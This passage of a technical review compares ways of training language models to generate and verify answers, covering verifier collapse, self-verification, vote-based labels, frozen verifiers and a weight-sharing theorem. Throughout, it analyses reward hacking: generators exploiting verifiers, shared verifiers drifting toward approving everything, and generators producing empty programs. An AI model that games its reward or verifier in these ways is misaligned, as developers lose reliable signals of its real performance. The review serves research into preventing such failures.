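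Neither penalizing the model for moving away from an earlier version nor switching from a simple form of reinforcement learning to GRPO prevented the fall. In shorter runs of 20 steps each, the pass rate under both reinforcement learning methods ended an average of about 17 points below its peak. Lin attributes this to the model narrowing to a few brittle patterns that once earned rewards and losing its more general programming skill, but the experiments don't test this directly.

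The shorter runs are weaker evidence than their 17-point drop suggests. The highest of 20 noisy measurements will usually be above the last one, even if the model hasn't changed, so part of the drop is probably chance. The test results are also inconsistent. After five short runs, the trained models solved 12% of one set of new problems and 42% of another, while a larger untrained model solved 38% and 34%. The collapse during the long training run is much harder to dismiss, though it happened in a single run.

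Exact grading doesn't usually end in collapse. In the arithmetic experiments, models with a perfect verifier improved without collapsing over 500 steps, and exact rewards also worked well for explaining access decisions. Lin's collapse is therefore more likely to have come from how the rewards changed the weights than from exact grading itself.

This kind of collapse is at least easy to notice, because the reward falls along with the quality of the answers. Lin ended each short run soon after the point where the previous one had peaked, and started the next from the best version so far. After ten runs, the larger model's pass rate was 22%, compared with 12% without this rule. If a generator has learned to exploit its verifier, the same rule would keep the wrong version, because the reward is highest when the exploitation is worst.

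## When is it better to train the two roles together?

The main argument for joint training is that a frozen verifier can go out of date when the generator changes, as happened with Chen and Pan's image generator. A verifier that keeps learning can train on the generator's current mistakes instead of the ones it made before training began.

Learning to recognise mistakes may help a model avoid them, and learning to solve problems may help it judge solutions. A single model that does both jobs also takes less memory than two, and it can practise verifying on the answers it generates.

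Some kinds of joint training offer only some of these benefits. RL Tango, a 2025 method, trains two models together, a generator and a verifier. The verifier can keep up with the generator, but the system has to run two models, and neither gains directly from the other's practice. Using one model in both roles, as the finished version of DeepSeekMath-V2 does, offers all three benefits. But every update to the generator then also changes the verifier, which makes always-yes collapse possible.

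A designer also has to decide whether the verifier's verdicts should affect the generator's reward. A model can practise checking even if its verdicts have no effect on that reward.

### Learning to answer by learning to check

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, some models trained only on that exercise. The researchers used three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, and problems from the DAPO set. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 128 problems, and a program compared them with reference answers. The researchers left out problems that the model had got wrong every time and kept a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The model then judged these answers and earned a reward when its verdict matched the program's, but never for solving a problem.

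After 1,000 steps, these models solved new problems about as well as models that had spent 1,000 steps learning to solve them. The researchers also tried three ways of combining the two kinds of training. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Checking only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
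| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Checking first, then answering | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating between the two | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Alternating worked best for two of the three models, though its lead over the better single-skill method was only 1.0 and 1.4 points.

Matching ordinary training is a modest achievement for the smallest model, because ordinary training helped it little. On 500 MATH problems, a majority vote of its answers was right 52.2% of the time before training, 54.2% after ordinary training on answering, and 55.2% after training on checking.

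Training on checking also produced much shorter solutions. The largest model averaged 1,152 tokens, compared with 4,458 after training on answering. The researchers suggest that a model that checks well does less pointless rechecking. As evidence, they report that the model trained on checking recovered more often from mistakes that GPT-4.1 had inserted into the opening steps of solutions. Another possible reason is that training on checking never rewards a model for writing a longer solution.

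The researchers conclude that learning to answer doesn't teach a model to check, but their results support this less clearly for the largest of the three models. Training on answering raised that model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training on checking. For the smallest model, accuracy changed by +0.4 points after training on answering and +16.7 after training on checking. For the middle model, the changes were −4.6 and +5.9 points.

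Sharing weights was safe here largely because an answer key determined the reward for both roles. A lenient verifier would have lost reward and could not have increased the generator's reward.

### Fresh mistakes and empty programs

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach to programming. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters wrote four programs for each problem, and real tests showed which ones worked. The same model then compared the programs in pairs and scored each one from 1 to 10. The generator's reward depended only on the tests, and the verifier's on how well its scores matched the test results.

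After 150 training steps, the joint model wrote better programs than a model trained only to write them. Its first attempt was correct more often on two sets of programming problems, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. Both models were limited to eight outputs per problem during training, so the joint model had practised writing half as many programs.

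Singh and colleagues also tested whether the verifier benefits from training on the generator's latest mistakes. In one version, the verifier trained on programs that the original model had written before training began, and in the other, on the generator's current programs. When each model then chose among its own programs, the one trained on current programs did better on all three benchmarks. Both versions trained the verifier and used one model for the two roles, so this is good evidence that the age of the examples matters.

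Accurate labels did not prevent every problem. Let *v* be the verifier's score for a program, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and let *y* be 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. A natural reward is

1 − |*v* − *y*|

With this reward, the verifier learned to give every program a score near 0.5. A score of 0.5 always earns a reward of 0.5, which is also the average reward for guessing 0 or 1 at random, so an unsure verifier gains nothing by choosing 0 or 1. Singh and colleagues therefore gave a reward only when the score was within 0.2 of the truth.

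The other problem was with the generator, which could start writing empty or obviously broken programs if the verifier trained on pairs in which both programs failed. These programs are easy to judge, so the verifier's reward stayed high while the programs got worse. Singh and colleagues prevented this by using only pairs with at least one working program.

It is surprising that this could happen, since an empty program earns the generator nothing. One possible explanation is that the generator learns nothing from a problem when all four of its programs fail. For that problem, only the verifier's reward then changes the shared weights. With two separate models, that reward would change only the verifier.

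### A verifier that learns from votes

Both of those systems needed outside labels. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier without them. It starts from majority-vote reward, which can collapse as a model learns to agree with itself, and adds a verifier that learns from the votes and filters them.

For each problem, the model writes 32 answers, and the most common one becomes a provisional label. The model then judges up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer. The system keeps the problem only if more than half of the verdicts are favourable. The model then gives the same number of verdicts on a solution that reached the least common answer. It earns a reward for approving the most common answer and for rejecting the least common one. Whenever it rejects a solution, it writes six revisions and earns a reward for each that reaches the most common answer.

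A verifier trained on labels that come from votes can still learn to overrule a vote. The most common answer is usually right and the least common one is probably wrong, so the labels are useful despite their errors. If the verifier learns general signs of bad reasoning from them, it can sometimes find the same signs in a popular wrong answer.

This happened to some extent with the smallest model, a Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights. The verifier accepted about 78% of wrong majority answers at first and just over half by the end, while rejecting only about 5% of right ones throughout. If 70% of majority answers are right, that change raises the share of kept problems with correct labels from 74% to 82%. The measured share rose more, from 75% to 88%, probably because the generator was improving too. With majority votes alone, the share stayed at around 70%.

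Across three models, training the two roles together raised average accuracy on four tests by 4.7 to 5.9 points more than training with majority-vote reward alone. These gains are for answers after the model had checked them and revised any it rejected, which the models trained on votes alone had not been trained to do. On first attempts, the gains were 2.7 to 3.8 points.

For the smallest model, much of that gain depended on Pan and colleagues letting each update raise an answer's probability further than ordinary majority-vote training does. With the usual limit, the gain on first attempts fell from 3.8 points to 1.3. Majority-vote training collapsed when they gave it the looser limit, so the verifier may help partly by making faster learning safe.

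How the verifier was trained also mattered. Pan and colleagues combined majority votes with an existing method that doesn't balance the two kinds of example and uses a different reinforcement learning algorithm. A Llama model trained this way learned to reject nearly every solution, the opposite of always-yes collapse. Its accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to almost zero, and then its first attempts got much worse too.

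The labels come from the model's own votes, so outside information can't explain why sharing weights worked here. It may have worked because the run was short. Training went through the MATH problems twice, or roughly 230 steps, whereas Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote run on harder problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The experiment therefore shows that the verifier improves the labels for a while, but a longer run might still collapse.

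### Freezing the verifier

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, tested what happens when the verifier in a system of this kind stops learning. Their main model was a Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, and the role of its verifier depended on how strongly the model's answers agreed:

| Share giving the most common answer | Label for the generator | Training for the verifier |
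|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | The most common answer | Learns to match that label |
| 40% to 60% | The most common answer | None |
| Below 40% | The most common answer that the verifier approves | Learns to match that label |

If the verifier approves none of the five leading answers to an uncertain problem, the system skips it.

The generator did worse on all five benchmarks when the verifier was frozen than when it kept learning. On the 2025 AIME, freezing the verifier lowered the generator's accuracy from 18.2% to 9.8%, and the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right from 47.0% to 28.8%. The frozen verifier's error rate rose above 35% as the generator changed, while the learning verifier's error rate fell.

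Pan and colleagues found much the same. When they excluded the verifier from training, the small Qwen model's average accuracy on first attempts dropped from 36.9% to 33.4%, close to its accuracy with majority votes alone.

Both results show that the verifier needs training, but not that it has to train alongside the generator. The frozen verifier was the original model, which had never learned to judge. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the small Qwen model's verdicts on MATH problems were right 55.8% of the time before training and 81.2% after. Freezing the verifier prevented it both from learning to judge and from keeping up with the generator.

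A fairer test would train the verifier first and then freeze it. Wu and Raghunathan did this with reference solutions, and their frozen verifier helped improve a generator that had stopped learning. But they didn't compare it with a verifier that kept training.

The labels in Li and colleagues' system also came from the model. For uncertain problems, the verifier helps choose the label that it then learns to match, so it can reinforce its own mistakes. This didn't ruin the training run, which lasted about 440 steps, or one pass through 14,000 DAPO problems. Average accuracy on six benchmarks reached 42.5%, compared with 32.7% for majority-vote reward and 45.6% for training with true labels. Part of the gain over majority-vote reward came from an extra reward for variety in solution length.

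### Does sharing weights limit reward hacking?

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* that sharing weights between the generator and the verifier reduces the scope for reward hacking, even though it might seem to make it easier for training to corrupt the verifier.

The system handles planning tasks, such as rearranging a stack of blocks. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights translates the task from ordinary language into a formal description, and a conventional program called a solver searches for a plan. The same model writes the description, judges it, and repairs it if the solver fails. These three roles share about 95% of the weights.

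The judge learns to predict whether the solver will succeed, so its labels come from outside the model. But the solver can only show that a description has a plan, not that it describes the right task. If the model leaves out a difficult goal, the solver may succeed on an easier problem.

After eight training cycles and about 12,000 solver calls, the system produced a description with a valid plan for 70.8% of tasks, and one that was also faithful to the original for 66.3%. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the solver's results alone reached 39.8% and 25.6%.

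Their theorem concerns small changes to the weights. It defines a hacking direction,

*g* = ∇(generator's reward) − *a* ∇(correctness)

where *a* is a positive constant. This is the direction that raises the generator's reward fastest after subtracting the part that correctness explains. For a change of fixed size, the largest possible gain from hacking is proportional to the length of *g*, counting only the directions in which the weights are free to move. If each component of *g* is an independent random number with standard deviation σ, and there are *d* free directions, the expected length is about

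σ√*d*

Training can change all *P* weights of a separate generator, so its scope for hacking grows as σ√*P*. For a shared model, the proof considers only changes that leave the judging and repairing roles unaffected, and it assumes that any change to the shared weights would affect at least one of those roles. Only the generator's *h* private weights can then change, so the scope for hacking is at most about σ√*h*. In this system, about 1.67% of the weights are private to each role, so sharing would reduce the scope for hacking to roughly an eighth.

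The proof is valid under its assumptions, but they exclude the main danger of sharing. In always-yes collapse, an update to the shared weights makes the judge more lenient, while the theorem covers only updates that leave the judge unchanged. Real training optimizes a weighted sum of the three roles' objectives, so it can make the judge slightly worse if the generator's reward rises enough. With separate models, updating the generator can't change the judge.

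Opportunities for hacking are also probably not spread evenly over all the weights. If they were, larger generators should exploit a verifier more, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the true scores of larger and smaller generators peaked after about the same amount of optimisation.

The solver provides some of this system's protection against a lenient judge. A judge that approves descriptions the solver rejects does badly at its own task. The judge's score also adds at most 0.3 to the generator's reward, while success with the solver adds 1. Both features limit the benefit of leniency, and would do so even if the generator and judge were separate models.

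Training on the solver's verdicts can't teach the judge to reject unfaithful descriptions, because the solver accepts any description that has a plan. Yet among descriptions with a plan, the judge gave faithful ones an average score of 0.76 and unfaithful ones 0.48. A perfect predictor of the solver's verdict would have given them all a score of 1. The judge may have given unfaithful descriptions lower scores because they resembled failed ones. If so, it was useful partly because it still predicted the solver's verdict imperfectly, and longer training could remove the benefit.

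Zhang and colleagues also compared the shared model with three separate models of the same size, on block puzzles with disguised names. The shared model solved 71% and the separate models solved none. This gap may not be strong support for the theorem, because a puzzle counted as solved when the solver found a valid plan, and reward hacking should make that more common. The score of zero suggests that the separate models failed to learn the task at all. The generator also scored zero when it trained alone, while an untrained model of the same size solved 32% with the solver's help.

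The system also scored zero on these puzzles when it had the writing and repairing roles but no judge. That is hard to reconcile with another test, in which Zhang and colleagues report that a version without a judge produced faithful descriptions with valid plans for 13% of the same puzzles.

### When a dedicated verifier does better

Even when the labels are sound and the verifier doesn't collapse, one model may not do both jobs as well as two separate models. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict what a program will print, using the output from running each program as the label. A model with this skill can check a program against test cases without running it.

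Some models learned both to write programs and to predict their outputs, while others learned only to predict. The researchers tested both kinds on programs written for two sets of competition problems, DMC and LCB-IO. The table shows how often the models' first prediction was right.

| Model | Training | DMC | LCB-IO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM, a coding model from Meta | Both skills | 80.2% | 86.5% |
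| CWM | Prediction only | 85.0% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Both skills | 68.4% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Prediction only | 74.6% | 80.1% |

A dedicated Qwen verifier was also better than the joint model at choosing among candidate programs, although both started from the same base model. Maimon and colleagues suggest that combining the roles is harder for models with limited capacity, and in their tests it reduced the Qwen model's performance more than CWM's.

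The joint models also had less practice at prediction, which made up only 15% of their training tasks. This could account for some or all of the difference, even if the two skills don't interfere with each other. A lack of training time is a less likely explanation, because the runs lasted 10,000 updates for CWM and 4,000 for Qwen, compared with Singh and colleagues' 150 steps.

Learning to check didn't clearly improve first attempts either, but it helped when the model could revise them. In another run, CWM learned to write programs, predict their outputs and repair them. On DMC, its first program was right for 57.8% of problems, compared with 60.8% for a version trained only to write programs. The joint model reached 63.2% when it used its own predictions to decide what to repair.

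As in Singh and colleagues' experiment, real test results determined the generator's reward, so training did not reward the model for making its predictions more favourable. A dedicated verifier can check answers better here, but it isn't needed to prevent reward hacking. A developer can also keep updating such a verifier on the generator's latest answers, as in RL Tango, but this requires enough memory and computing power to train two models.
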